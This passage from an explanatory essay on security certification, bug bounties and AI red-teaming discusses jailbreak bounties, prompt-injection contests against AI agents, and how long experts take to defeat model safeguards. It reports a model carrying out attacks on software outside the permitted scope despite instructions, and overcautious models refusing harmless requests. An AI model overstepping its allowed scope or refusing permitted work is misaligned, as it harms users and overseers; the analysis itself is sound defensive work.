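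The allegations remain unproven. In a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, chief executive Karun Kaushik apologised to customers and conceded that the company had fallen short of its own standard. He announced that Delve was removing some audit firms from its network, offering every active customer a free new audit and penetration test, and halting any automation that touched auditors' work. These measures may have been a response to weak audits, an attempt to keep worried customers, or both. Kaushik also said that an attacker had bought Delve's product under false pretences, stolen its data and used them in a smear campaign. The Tech reports that the start-up programme Y Combinator has since dropped the company.

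A customer who read one of these reports would have had little chance of noticing the repetition, which became visible only when somebody compared hundreds. The quality of an auditor is therefore also a credence attribute. The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, requires firms in its peer review programme to have another firm review their work once every three years, according to its *Peer Review Summary* (2025). A firm that signs hundreds of reports a year can therefore issue many of them between reviews. In May 2026 the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* described new guidance on firms that do SOC 2 work at high volume.

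According to the anonymous account, many of the author's business customers ticked a box without opening the report. Others asked to see the penetration test and the latest risk assessment, and the author's company lost several deals because it had nothing honest to send them. This is a single account, but it suggests that the follow-up questions had more effect than the original requirement. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* recommends such questions, including which systems the audit covered and whether the auditor had a conflict of interest, but notes that nobody can tell how common bad reports are. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on a flawed certificate may be legally liable.

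The price might also have been a clue. deepdelver reports that Delve first quoted $15,000 for a SOC 2 report, then came down to $6,000 with a second certificate and a 200-hour penetration test included. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the penetration test, it would have paid for testers at only $30 an hour. According to deepdelver, the customer got an automated scan instead.

### Penetration tests with a duty to repair

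Some buyers avoid this kind of substitution by specifying the penetration test themselves. The card networks do this in PCI DSS, a security standard they impose by contract on companies that store, process or transmit card data. Companies subject to its testing rule must run penetration tests from outside and inside their networks at least once a year and after any significant change. They must then fix any exploitable weaknesses and retest to confirm that the fixes work. Qualified employees may do the testing if they are independent of the people who run the systems.

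The rule covers only the systems that hold card data or could affect its security. A merchant can narrow the test by separating those systems from the rest of its network, though it must also test the separation. This scope suits the card networks, which care about stolen card numbers, but a customer who cares about stolen medical records learns little from the result.

Companies that pass a required assessment can still be breached. Heartland Payment Systems, a US card processor, had passed its PCI DSS assessment before intruders stole about 130 million card numbers in 2008. Visa then removed Heartland from its list of compliant processors. The assessor may well have missed something, or the company may have fallen out of compliance afterwards. But if every breach is treated as proof that the company was not compliant, breaches cannot be used as evidence that the standard is inadequate.

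FedRAMP, the programme through which US agencies approve cloud services, requires more. Under its traditional route, an accredited outside assessor carries out a penetration test every year, following guidance that specifies which kinds of attack to try, including an attempt by one customer to reach another customer's data. The provider normally has 30 days to repair a high-risk weakness, 90 for a moderate one and 180 for a low one. Agencies see much more than a certificate, because they can read the assessment and the list of unrepaired weaknesses.

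Anderson gives a reason why a clean test result offers little assurance even when the testers are good. In his example, a program has a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who works 1,000 hours a year will find about one bug in that time. A defender with ten million hours will find about 10,000, or 1% of the total, so the defender has very probably missed the attacker's bug. (Anderson's paper gives 100,000 and 10%, which would require ten times as many hours.) He acknowledges that the defender does better if one repair removes a whole class of bugs, or if the critical part of the system is small.

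A duty to repair still has some value, because each weakness a company fixes is one fewer for attackers to use. It is hard to measure how many breaches this prevents, because PCI DSS binds every company that handles card data, so there is no obvious comparison group of similar companies without the duty.

### Supplier schemes tied to public contracts

Since 2014, government departments in Britain have required suppliers on some contracts to hold a Cyber Essentials certificate, mainly where the supplier handles personal data or provides certain IT services. The scheme covers firewalls, secure settings, software updates, access control and malware protection. For the basic certificate, a supplier answers a questionnaire and an outside body reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the supplier's machines. Both certificates last a year.

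According to the UK government, organisations with the scheme's controls make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance. This is a correlation, and organisations that certify have probably thought about security already and might have made few claims anyway. The scheme also includes free insurance for many smaller organisations, and a small firm that got cover without looking for it may differ from one that bought a policy because it was worried.

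If selection explained the whole gap, certified organisations would have to have been about twelve times less likely to claim before they certified. That seems a lot, so the controls plausibly account for some of the gap, but we cannot determine how much from the claims figure. The government's 2024 evaluation of the scheme relied heavily on organisations' reports of their own experience. These reports are useful evidence of why suppliers certify and what it costs them, but weaker evidence of whether they suffer fewer attacks as a result.

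Since the end of 2017, US Department of Defense contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information have had to meet 110 security requirements. For years, the department mostly relied on their word that they complied. From 2020, it asked many of them to calculate and submit a score, which can range from −203 to 110.

In 2021 MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported a self-assessed score of 104. A consultant it later hired put the true score at −142, and the company did not correct its entry for almost a year. According to the US Justice Department, it paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle the government's claims. The case shows how far a self-attestation can differ from an outsider's assessment, but a single case can't show how common inflated scores were.

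The department responded with CMMC, which began to appear in contracts in November 2025. Many contractors may assess themselves in the first year, but from November 2026 the department plans to generally require an outside assessment for work with this kind of information. The certificate lasts three years, and a senior official at the contractor must affirm each year that the company still complies. A contractor that scores at least 88 out of 110 can get a conditional certificate if none of its gaps are among the most serious, and then has 180 days to close them. It is too early to know whether certified contractors lose less information to spies and criminals.

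### What a buyer can take from these schemes

None of these cases isolates the effect of a required test on security. Edelman's comparison, the most careful of them, found that sellers with TRUSTe's lax seal tended to be worse than sellers without it. The schemes that look more useful share some features that TRUSTe lacked, and theory suggests that these features matter.

A fixed scope keeps the seller from choosing an easy examination. Protection profiles set the scope for firewalls, and the list of required attacks sets it for cloud services. The scope must also match what the buyer cares about, so a city could not rely on a card-data test to protect its residents' benefit records.

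The test must be one that some sellers fail. The rejection rate alone is a poor guide, since TRUSTe rejected 12% of applicants and still certified a worse group than average. Buyers could learn more by giving an assessor a system with known flaws and seeing how many the assessor finds.

A retest matters because a list of weaknesses doesn't make anyone safer until the seller acts on it. PCI DSS and FedRAMP both require repairs as well as annual tests. A SOC 2 report describes a period that has already ended, so the buyer has to ask what has changed since.

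When false claims are rarely caught, the penalty must be large to deter them. In the invented market for AI assistants, a false claim of soundness could raise the price from $40,000 to $100,000. If buyers or regulators expose one false claim in twenty, the penalty must exceed $1.2 million per sale for the expected penalty to outweigh the $60,000 gain. TRUSTe mainly punished members by taking away the seal, and its membership figures imply roughly one revocation for every 5,000 years of membership. Defence contractors face a more serious threat because the US government can recover three times its losses under the False Claims Act.

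However, strict schemes are slow and expensive, and sellers avoid them if they can. When Edelman studied BBBOnLine, it had issued only 631 privacy seals and had a backlog of applications. It later closed the programme to new applicants, apparently because so few websites had joined. A website could skip the stricter seal and lose few visitors, but a defence contractor that refuses a required CMMC assessment cannot win the contract.

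## Bug bounties as evidence of safety

A buyer who distrusts an assessor paid by the seller may have more trust in outsiders who are paid only when they find a flaw. If a company offers thousands of dollars for a flaw and nobody collects, its product seems hard to break. Security economists have tried to turn this intuition into a measurement.

### The price at which nobody reports a flaw

In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) proposed measuring security in dollars. His "cost to break" is the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in a system. A company can set a lower limit on this cost by offering a reward for every new flaw, repairing each one, and waiting for the reports to stop. If a $20,000 reward then goes unclaimed, the company can argue that breaking the product costs at least $20,000, because anyone who could do it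 for less would have claimed the reward.

The company can also put an upper limit on a rival's figure without the rival's consent. If it offers $5,000 for a flaw in the rival's product and someone sells it one, a criminal could have bought the same flaw at that price. A trusted third party would confirm the purchase but keep the details from the rival, so that the rival couldn't fix a flaw that its competitor paid to find. The drawback is that this leaves the rival's customers exposed.

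Schechter suggests that a system that costs $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief. He adds in a footnote that this holds only if the thief can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts. A thief can do so with software that thousands of organisations use, so an unclaimed reward is more useful for comparing two products than for deciding what either can safely protect.

Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, treats a bug bounty as an auction with one buyer, the company, and many possible sellers. The reward rises until somebody claims it, then returns to its low starting level. In his example, it starts at $100 and reaches $436 after 14 days without a claim. (Ozment gives the increase as $1 a day, but his totals require $1 an hour.) A searcher who has found a flaw can wait for a higher reward, but somebody else may report it first.

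Ozment recommends starting with a high reward, because searchers must learn an unfamiliar product before they can find anything. The company should also promise to keep the auction open for a minimum period or until it has paid out a minimum sum. A third party should hold the money and judge the reports, so that the company can't dismiss a valid report as a duplicate. He also recommends keeping the exact number of searchers secret, since searchers who know they are few could agree to wait for a higher reward. This secrecy helps the company, but its customers need to know how many people searched.

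The security researcher Rainer Böhme compared bug challenges and auctions with three other markets. Brokers buy flaws and pass them to subscribers, insurers price the risk of an attack, and traders in "exploit derivatives" bet on whether anyone will find a flaw. Financial Cryptography's *The Market Price of a Vulnerability* (2006) quotes his tentative conclusion that derivatives and insurance were both acceptable, but that derivatives gave a timelier indication and insurance would probably cost more to arrange.

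In *Information Security Economics*, Anderson and Moore describe the derivatives as contracts that an issuer sells in pairs, one of which pays out if nobody finds a flaw by a certain date and the other if somebody does. If the first pays $100 and trades at $80, traders put the chance that nobody will find a flaw by that date at roughly 80%. A high price would not show whether the product is strong or nobody is examining it, and the two sides would have to agree in advance on what counts as a flaw. Anderson and Moore also report the criticism that all these markets may increase the number of known flaws by encouraging more people to search.

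### What an unclaimed reward leaves open

Suppose a company offers $25,000 for a serious flaw. A skilled searcher expects to spend 100 hours on it and could earn $100 an hour elsewhere, so the search costs $10,000. The search is worth starting only if the chance of collecting the reward is above 40%. If a rival would report the flaw first half the time, the chance of finding it must be above 80%. A searcher who estimates that chance at 30% won't look, and the company will receive no report, just as it would if an expert had looked and found nothing.

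The strength of a bug bounty as evidence of safety depends heavily on how many people search for flaws. In the invented market for AI assistants, half the products are sound, and vendors of sound products need a price of at least $80,000. Suppose a sound assistant has no flaw that qualifies for the reward, while an unsound one has a flaw that each serious searcher has a 5% chance of finding, independently of the others.

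| Serious searchers | Chance that an unsound assistant's reward goes unclaimed | Chance that an assistant with an unclaimed reward is sound | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | $70,000 |
| 5 | 77% | 56% | $74,000 |
| 20 | 36% | 74% | $84,000 |
| 60 | 5% | 96% | $97,000 |

At least fourteen people have to search seriously before an unclaimed reward is good enough evidence to keep sound vendors in the market. If they all try the same approach, their searches provide little more evidence than one person's would.

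An unclaimed reward also provides no evidence about flaws that the rules exclude. If the company decides which reports qualify, it can keep a reward unclaimed by judging reports strictly.

Other buyers may pay more for a flaw than the company does. *Bucks for Bugs*, an old Dark Reading article, put legitimate prices at $2,000 to $10,000 and the black-market price of a ready-to-use exploit at $20,000 to $30,000. Part of the difference pays for extra work. *What is the right price for a security vulnerability?* explains that buyers who plan to exploit flaws want simple, reliable ones and a steady supply, and that meeting these demands costs more than hunting for flaws for fun. It also says some brokers buy flaws from hobbyists and resell them at a much higher price.

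Ozment points out that a standing reward gives some protection against black-market sales, since anyone who buys a flaw can also report it and collect the reward. Someone should therefore eventually report a widely traded flaw. A flaw that one attacker keeps for private use may go unreported, and a searcher can sell a flaw to criminals after reporting it, while the company is still working on the repair.

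Black-market prices are also hard to interpret. In December 2005, two or three groups were competing to sell copies of an exploit for a Windows flaw, at a reported price of $4,000. Financial Cryptography took that price as a measure of Windows security, but it shows what a copy cost once the exploit existed, while the cost to break concerns the work of finding the flaw.

### What software bounties have found

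Netscape coined the term "bug bounty" in 1995, when it set aside $50,000 for a programme that barred public disclosure of the flaws it paid for. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013), the best-known study of later programmes, compared about three years of rewards for the browsers Chrome and Firefox. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 flaws in Chrome, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 in Firefox. Each programme cost about as much as employing one full-time security researcher.

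Bug bounties accounted for 28% of the repaired flaws in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's. The bounties were good value, but about three quarters of the known flaws were found in other ways, so even an active bounty program could not replace a company's own testing.

Finifter and colleagues found that Firefox had many more critical flaws than Chrome, which they attributed to a difference in how the two browsers are built. But Chrome's program paid more than twice as many rewards, so a customer who only counted rewards would have concluded that Firefox was more than twice as secure. The counts were not directly comparable, because Mozilla paid a flat $3,000 per flaw, while Google paid an average of about $1,160 on a scale that rewarded minor flaws as well as serious ones.

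An old bug bounty programme may receive few reports because its product's flaws have largely been fixed, or because bug hunters have left despite good pay. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2017) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne, which runs bounties for other organisations. A bug hunter's chance of finding another flaw in the same product fell quickly with each find, and rewards did not rise fast enough to compensate. This gave bug hunters good reason to move to newly opened programmes, where the easy flaws were still available.

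*Making Markets for Information Security* (Wachs, 2022) used a much larger HackerOne dataset of 124,172 publicly listed reports that 14,371 researchers made to 502 organisations between 2014 and 2021. About 19% of the reports led to a visible payment. The median payment was $300 and the mean was $1,047, so an advertised maximum is a poor guide to what a typical researcher can expect.

Researchers also returned to the same organisations more often over time. Those with at least two reports in a year submitted between two and three reports per organisation in the early years and nearly four by 2020 and 2021. This is consistent with new programmes attracting researchers, since a researcher can try several and settle on the most rewarding. But it means that a long list of registered researchers may overstate how many new people examine a product.

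Wachs cites a 2019 HackerOne survey in which about 40% of respondents took part in bug bounties to learn and build a career, and 14% for the money. The sample was not representative, but if many searchers care more about recognition than cash, the size of an unclaimed reward is a poor measure of how much it would cost to break in. A secrecy clause could also drive away skilled people whom a higher reward would not bring back.

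Buyers see very little of what these programmes find. Organisations disclosed only 9% of the reports in Wachs's data, and publicly listed reports were about a fifth of all reports HackerOne handled. If private programmes disclosed nothing, outsiders could read about 2% of the total. Wachs also found that organisations disclosed more when they were new to the platform, by about 2 percentage points after he controlled for the organisation, the researcher and the year. He interprets this as an effort to show researchers that the organisation treats them well. Once it has that reputation, it has less reason to publish, even if its customers still want the information.

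It is also uncertain how much a product improves as searchers find more flaws. Anderson and Moore describe a dispute over whether removing one flaw makes much difference when many remain. Ozment found that people tended to rediscover the same flaws in the FreeBSD operating system, and he and Schechter found that discoveries in its unchanged core slowed over six years. Both results suggest that flaws were running out, although searchers may also have lost interest in old code.

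*Bug Bounties Fail to Find Many Software Flaws, Researchers Say* (Lemos, 2015) reports that a model by researchers from MIT, Harvard, Facebook and a bounty platform suggested that paying for private reports works best on flaws that are easy to find. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* adds that defenders in the model could reduce attackers' stock of unknown flaws more efficiently by rewarding better search tools. These results come from a simulation rather than a measurement, but it is striking that HackerOne, which sells bounties, publicised a limit on them.

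### Bounties for AI systems

In 2021, Avin and colleagues argued for bounties on bias and safety problems in AI, partly because most knowledge of AI's harms came from academics and journalists, who had limited access to the systems and were often on hostile terms with their developers. They cited Twitter's image-cropping contest, in which the company published the algorithm's code, gave entrants about a week, and offered a first prize of $3,500. The winner showed that the algorithm favoured faces that looked slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned. But Twitter had promised prizes for the best entries, so the payouts alone did not show how serious the bias was.

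AI developers have since opened much larger programmes of two kinds. Anthropic and OpenAI have paid specialists to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer a whole set of forbidden questions. Google and Microsoft mostly pay for flaws that would let an attacker harm another user.

| Programme | What earns a reward | What does not | Top reward | Who may take part |
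|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A universal jailbreak for questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Isolated failures; harm of other kinds | $25,000 | Researchers whom Anthropic invited or approved |
| OpenAI biology bounties, July and August 2025 | A universal jailbreak that answers ten biological or chemical safety questions | Other topics | $25,000 | Vetted specialists who sign a non-disclosure agreement |
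| Google, October 2025 | Attacks that make an AI product take harmful actions or leak data, among others | Jailbreaks and harmful answers in the searcher's own session | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | The public |
| Microsoft Copilot, 2025 | Security flaws in Copilot products, including manipulation that affects other users | Attacks that affect only the searcher; wrong or offensive answers | $30,000 | The public, if they keep the flaw secret until Microsoft repairs it |

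OpenAI added a public safety bounty in March 2026. It covers attacks in which hostile text on a web page or in a document takes control of an AI agent, but only if the attack works at least half the time. General jailbreaks do not qualify. A success threshold like this saves staff from chasing reports they can't reproduce, but it also excludes attacks that work one time in ten, even though an attacker could retry them.

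None of these programmes would pay a resident who found that the city's assistant gave wrong advice about housing benefit. Google leaves out harmful answers, arguing that user feedback is a better way to collect them because developers fix such problems through long-term work on the model. That seems reasonable for the developer, but it leaves the buyer without outside evidence on the failures it is most likely to face.

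Google and Microsoft publish payout totals that are hard to interpret, because they don't show how many people looked for flaws or how many flaws remain. Google said it had paid more than $430,000 for AI-related reports in the two years before its 2025 programme. Microsoft paid $1.6 million for over 600 reports on its cloud and AI products in a research challenge that ended in April 2025.

The most informative results come from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bounty on a prototype set of filters for the model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. The reward required answers to all ten questions, so the result does not rule out a jailbreak that worked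 on nine.

The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic built a lighter version and opened it to the public for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got answers to all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid $55,000. The system, the questions and the participants had all changed since the earlier test, so the comparison can't show which change mattered. But a buyer who had relied on the earlier result would have had evidence about a different product.

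### What 3,000 clean tries allow

A simple calculation shows how much a run of failed attacks can prove. Suppose each try has the same chance p of making the system fail, and the tries are independent. The chance of n tries without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the rate p at which the chance of no failures in n independent tests, (1 − p)^n, is 5%. When p is small, this rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is the approximate upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate.

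After 3,000 tries without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%. If the city's assistant had 2,000 conversations a day like those tries, that rate would mean two failures a day. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million tries without a failure.

This rule also makes Anthropic's two results less surprising together. If each of the 183 people in the first bounty counts as one try, their failure is compatible with a success rate of up to 1.6%. In the public test, 4 of 339 people (1.2%) answered every question, and only one of them (0.3%) did so with a universal jailbreak. Both rates are below 1.6%, so the first result could not have ruled out the second even if the system had not changed.

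If testers find one failure in n attempts, the upper bound on the failure rate is slightly larger, about 4.7/n. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that red-teamers had made about 198,000 attempts on a newer version of its filters and found one high-risk weakness. If those attempts were independent, the upper bound would be about 0.0024%, or one in 42,000.

But attempts in a bounty are not independent. A searcher who fails changes the wording and tries again, so a hundred attempts may be variations on one idea. Suppose 30 people make 100 attempts each. If each person's attempts all succeed or fail together, the 3,000 attempts count as only 30, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 10%. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between one person's attempts, a standard correction divides 3,000 by 1 + 99 × 0.1, which leaves about 275 effective attempts and a bound of roughly 1.1%. The effective number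 falls further when searchers swap tips or use the same tools.

The attempts are also not a random sample of what the system will face. Bounty hunters try to cause a failure and most residents don't, so the failure rate in a bounty could greatly overstate the rate in ordinary use. It could also understate the danger from an attacker who has more time, more skill or a new idea. Bounty hunters also stop when they get discouraged, so the number of attempts depends on how the early ones went.

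One advantage of AI bounties over software bounties is that the developer of a hosted model can record every attempt, whereas a browser maker never hears from people who examined its code at home and found nothing. The AI developer could therefore publish how many people tried, for how long and with how many distinct approaches, which would make an unclaimed reward much easier for a buyer to interpret.

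### Whether to require a bounty, its terms or its results

A vendor can easily satisfy a clause that only requires a bounty to exist by offering a $100 reward with a narrow scope and no publicity. *Navigating vulnerability markets and bug bounty programs* rates bounties as a better policy for finding software flaws than either more testing during development or government purchases of critical vulnerabilities. That rating is a qualitative judgement about bounties in general, so it gives a buyer no reason to trust a particular one.

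A bounty's terms can be evidence of safety even before anyone reports a flaw, because a generous reward costs a vendor more if its product is unsound. If a vendor promises $20,000 for every serious flaw, it will pay $40,000 for a product with two findable flaws and $600,000 for one with thirty. That difference mostly disappears if the vendor can close the programme after the third report, so a buyer should ask for a minimum duration, money held by a third party, and an outside judge of what qualifies. The scope should name the version on sale and the failures the buyer cares about, and the rules should protect good-faith researchers from legal action.

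Results are more useful still, but a buyer can easily punish the wrong vendor. Ozment imagines a company that runs a bounty and repairs four flaws. A competitor without a bounty then advertises that nobody has found any flaws in its product, and takes the first company's customers. If buyers choose the vendor with the fewest reports, vendors will discourage reports. A buyer should instead ask how many people searched and for how long, how serious the valid reports were, how quickly the vendor repaired the flaws, and which flaws remain unrepaired.

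The city could reasonably ask the developer for these figures, since its model attracts skilled searchers. Requiring the forty-person integrator to run a bounty would be less useful. A local benefits assistant is unlikely to draw even the fourteen serious searchers that the earlier example required, and if nobody reports a flaw, the most likely explanation is that nobody looked. The same money would probably buy better evidence if the integrator paid a few testers for their time, whether or not they found anything.

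## How an AI red-teaming result differs from a penetration test

If the integrator pays a few testers, the city's purchasing office will probably expect a report like the penetration-test reports it already gets. Spring and Bawa, two officials at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, think the comparison mostly works. In *AI Red Teaming*, they argue that AI red-teaming is a form of software testing and that AI evaluators should build on more than four decades of experience testing software.

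They argue that several traits said to make AI special also occur in ordinary software. Faulty software in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths in the 1980s. Software that helps a car brake must cope with situations nobody planned for. A tiny change in input can also have drastic effects, as in the web server NGINX, where a few altered bytes could give an attacker control of the machine. Some ordinary software faults also come and go, because they depend on which of two operations finishes first.

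This is a good argument for keeping the routine of a penetration test, from the agreed scope to the retest, but it is weaker on unpredictability. The NGINX flaw was surprising, but a tester who found it could show it to an engineer, who could fix the code and check that the attack no longer worked. Spring and Bawa accept that AI needs some adaptation but don't discuss what a buyer should change in a contract. A purchasing office that copies its penetration-test clause will run into six problems, and extra terms can reduce most of them.

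### Deciding what counts as a failure

A penetration tester who copies the city's database of residents' questions has clearly succeeded. It is harder to say when an AI benefits assistant has failed. An answer could be correct for most people but leave out an exception that applies to one family in fifty, and two benefits officers might disagree about whether that is an error.

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six red-teaming exercises and 104 research papers and found no agreed definition of red-teaming. Some exercises looked for a specific danger, such as a risk to national security, while others looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. Two companies reported six to seven months of testing before release, whereas crowdworkers and visitors to a live event had 30 to 50 minutes per task. Some testers who were short of time kept returning to the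 same topic because they could easily get a bad answer on it.

Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with risks on which people may reasonably disagree, such as offensive language, and 19 dealt only with risks that nearly everyone would call a failure, such as leaks of private data. All six exercises found harmful behaviour, but only three produced public examples of it, and none led to a decision not to release the model. Feffer and colleagues relied on public accounts, so companies may have done more in private. Practice has also changed since 2024.

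Red-teaming results can seem to conflict even when their terms are defined precisely. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) reports that FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tried 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, it found no universal jailbreak, which it defined as an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports that AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested by late 2025. The two results are compatible because FAR.AI tested newer models and combined techniques that were already public, while AISI's experts develop new attacks when the old ones fail.

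FAR.AI also reported the cost of its search, a measure close to Schechter's cost to break. A universal jailbreak cost about $58 to find on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, while FAR.AI spent over $14,200 on each of the other two models without finding one. A buyer can use figures like these because FAR.AI applied the same fixed definition of failure and attack budget to all four models.

The city's contract could do the same in a schedule of failures. It might list telling an eligible resident that they don't qualify, revealing another person's details, and refusing an ordinary question about disability benefit. For each failure, it would give examples, say whether testers count it per question or per conversation, and name a benefits officer to settle disputes. Feffer and colleagues list questions that would help with the drafting, including which version the testers will examine, what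 level of risk is acceptable and who is responsible for repairs.

### Failures that happen only some of the time

A break-in that works once in a penetration test will usually work again until somebody repairs the fault. But an AI model can answer the same question correctly 999 times and wrongly the next time, because most models generate text partly at random.

Suppose the assistant has an independent 0.1% chance of failing in each conversation. At 2,000 conversations a day, the city would reach 10,000 in five days and could expect about ten failures. The chance of at least one failure in those 10,000 conversations is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or about 99.995%. That chance passes 50% after 693 conversations.

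For the chance of any failure in 10,000 uses to stay below 5%, the failure rate would have to be under about one in 195,000. By the rule of three, testers would need roughly 585,000 tries without a failure to support that claim. No practical test could therefore confirm a vendor's promise of no failures at all.

Real failures are not fully independent. Ten residents might ask about the same newly changed rule and all get the same wrong answer. If failures always came in groups of ten, 10,000 uses would still produce ten failures on average, but the chance of at least one failure would fall to about 63%. The expected number of failures and the harm each one does are therefore more useful to the city than that chance.

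An attacker can also keep trying until the assistant fails. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a month-long public contest to make AI agents break their own rules. Agents can take actions, such as sending an email or changing a file, as well as answer questions. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 simulated settings. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly.

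Zou and colleagues then replayed a selection of successful attacks on 19 models. With one attempt per type of forbidden behaviour, the models failed on 20% to 60% of the types. With ten attempts, most models failed on nearly all of them. These rates overstate what a beginner could do, because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked. However, an attacker can also collect attacks that worked for someone else.

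A later contest tested 13 models from late 2025. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 39% chance of at least one success after 100 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, and a similar chance after six on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

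These percentages also depend on the denominator. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them for judging, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions, and a vendor could truthfully quote either figure.

A contract can replace "no critical findings" with a maximum rate for each kind of failure and a required number of repetitions. For wrong advice on eligibility, the limit might be one conversation in a thousand. Confirming that rate takes about 3,000 test conversations without a failure. Some residents will still get wrong advice, so the contract should also require the integrator to keep records, find the people affected and help the city review their cases.

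### Flaws that no single patch removes

When a penetration tester finds a fault in a login page, a programmer can usually correct the few lines of code responsible. An AI model has no equivalent lines to correct, so its developer can instead train it further or add filters around it. These measures make a type of failure rarer but seldom eliminate it.

In the later contest, successful attacks on each model rose roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked. In Ozment and Schechter's study, by contrast, searchers found fewer flaws in an operating system's unchanged core as the years passed. But Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates, so many of the contest's 8,648 successes may be rewordings of a few ideas. The organisers also released new scenarios during the contest, which would have kept the count rising. The contest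 therefore can't show how many separate weaknesses the models had.

It did show that some weaknesses are broad, since one family of attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several companies. A defence against such a family could prevent many failures at once.

In May 2024, basic attacks got harmful answers from four leading chatbots in 90% to 100% of cases when AISI researchers tried each attack five times, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*. AISI has also measured progress by how long its experts take to defeat a model's safeguards. In a later comparison of two models released six months apart, an expert needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first, using a publicly known weakness. Finding one for the second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

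AISI attributes such gains mainly to extra layers of safeguards, including live monitoring, and to developers who look for universal jailbreaks and fix them quickly. But seven hours is still only a working day for one expert, and the comparison covers only two models and only biological misuse, which developers defend unusually well. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), by the head of AISI's red team, gives figures of about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful requests.

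A more capable model is not necessarily harder to break. AISI found little correlation between models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge and their resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, so the scores explain about a tenth of the variation in resistance). The city therefore can't assume that the assistant will be safer if an integrator switches to a more capable model.

A duty to repair and retest, like the one in PCI DSS, needs different wording for AI. If the vendor may retest with the same attacks, it can train the model to resist only those, while close variations still work. The contract should require people who did not help with the repair to test new attacks of the same type. They should report the failure rate before and after the repair, and how often the assistant now refuses harmless questions. Feffer and colleagues mention research in which safety training made a model refuse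 to explain how to buy a can of Coke. A benefits assistant that similarly refused questions about addiction would fail some of the residents who need it most.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and AISI points out that the developer can't patch those copies after release. If the integrator uses such a model, the contract should make the integrator responsible for filters and updates. When no repair lowers the failure rate enough, the integrator can limit what the assistant does, for example by having it draft an application that a staff member submits.

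### Versions that change after the test

In 2026, AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak that defeated the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 against malicious hacking requests. The Decoder reports that OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times and that AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. The updates may have fixed the problem, but a buyer would have had only OpenAI's assurance about the new safeguards, because AISI's finding applied to the earlier ones.

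A new model can be safer in one respect and more dangerous in another. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own tests of hacking-related jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But in AISI's simulated security exercise, Astra completed an attack on software outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off the filters that should block such attacks, so these rates don't describe the product on sale. Still, a buyer who had read only the refusal results would have expected Astra to be safer in every respect.

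Developers also apply results from one model to another. OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as strong proxies for those of GPT-5.5 Pro. That may be reasonable for closely related models, but a contract should require the vendor to say which results come from tests of the product being bought.

Penetration tests go out of date too, partly because attackers improve. In December 2026 AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median cost of $168 per run for the newer of the two. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and nobody was watching the network for intruders, so the result doesn't show that such models could reliably break into a real organisation. Britain's National Cyber Security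 Centre still told organisations to revisit their risk assessments. A city that relied on last year's penetration test of its servers would have reason to repeat it, even if nothing on them had changed.

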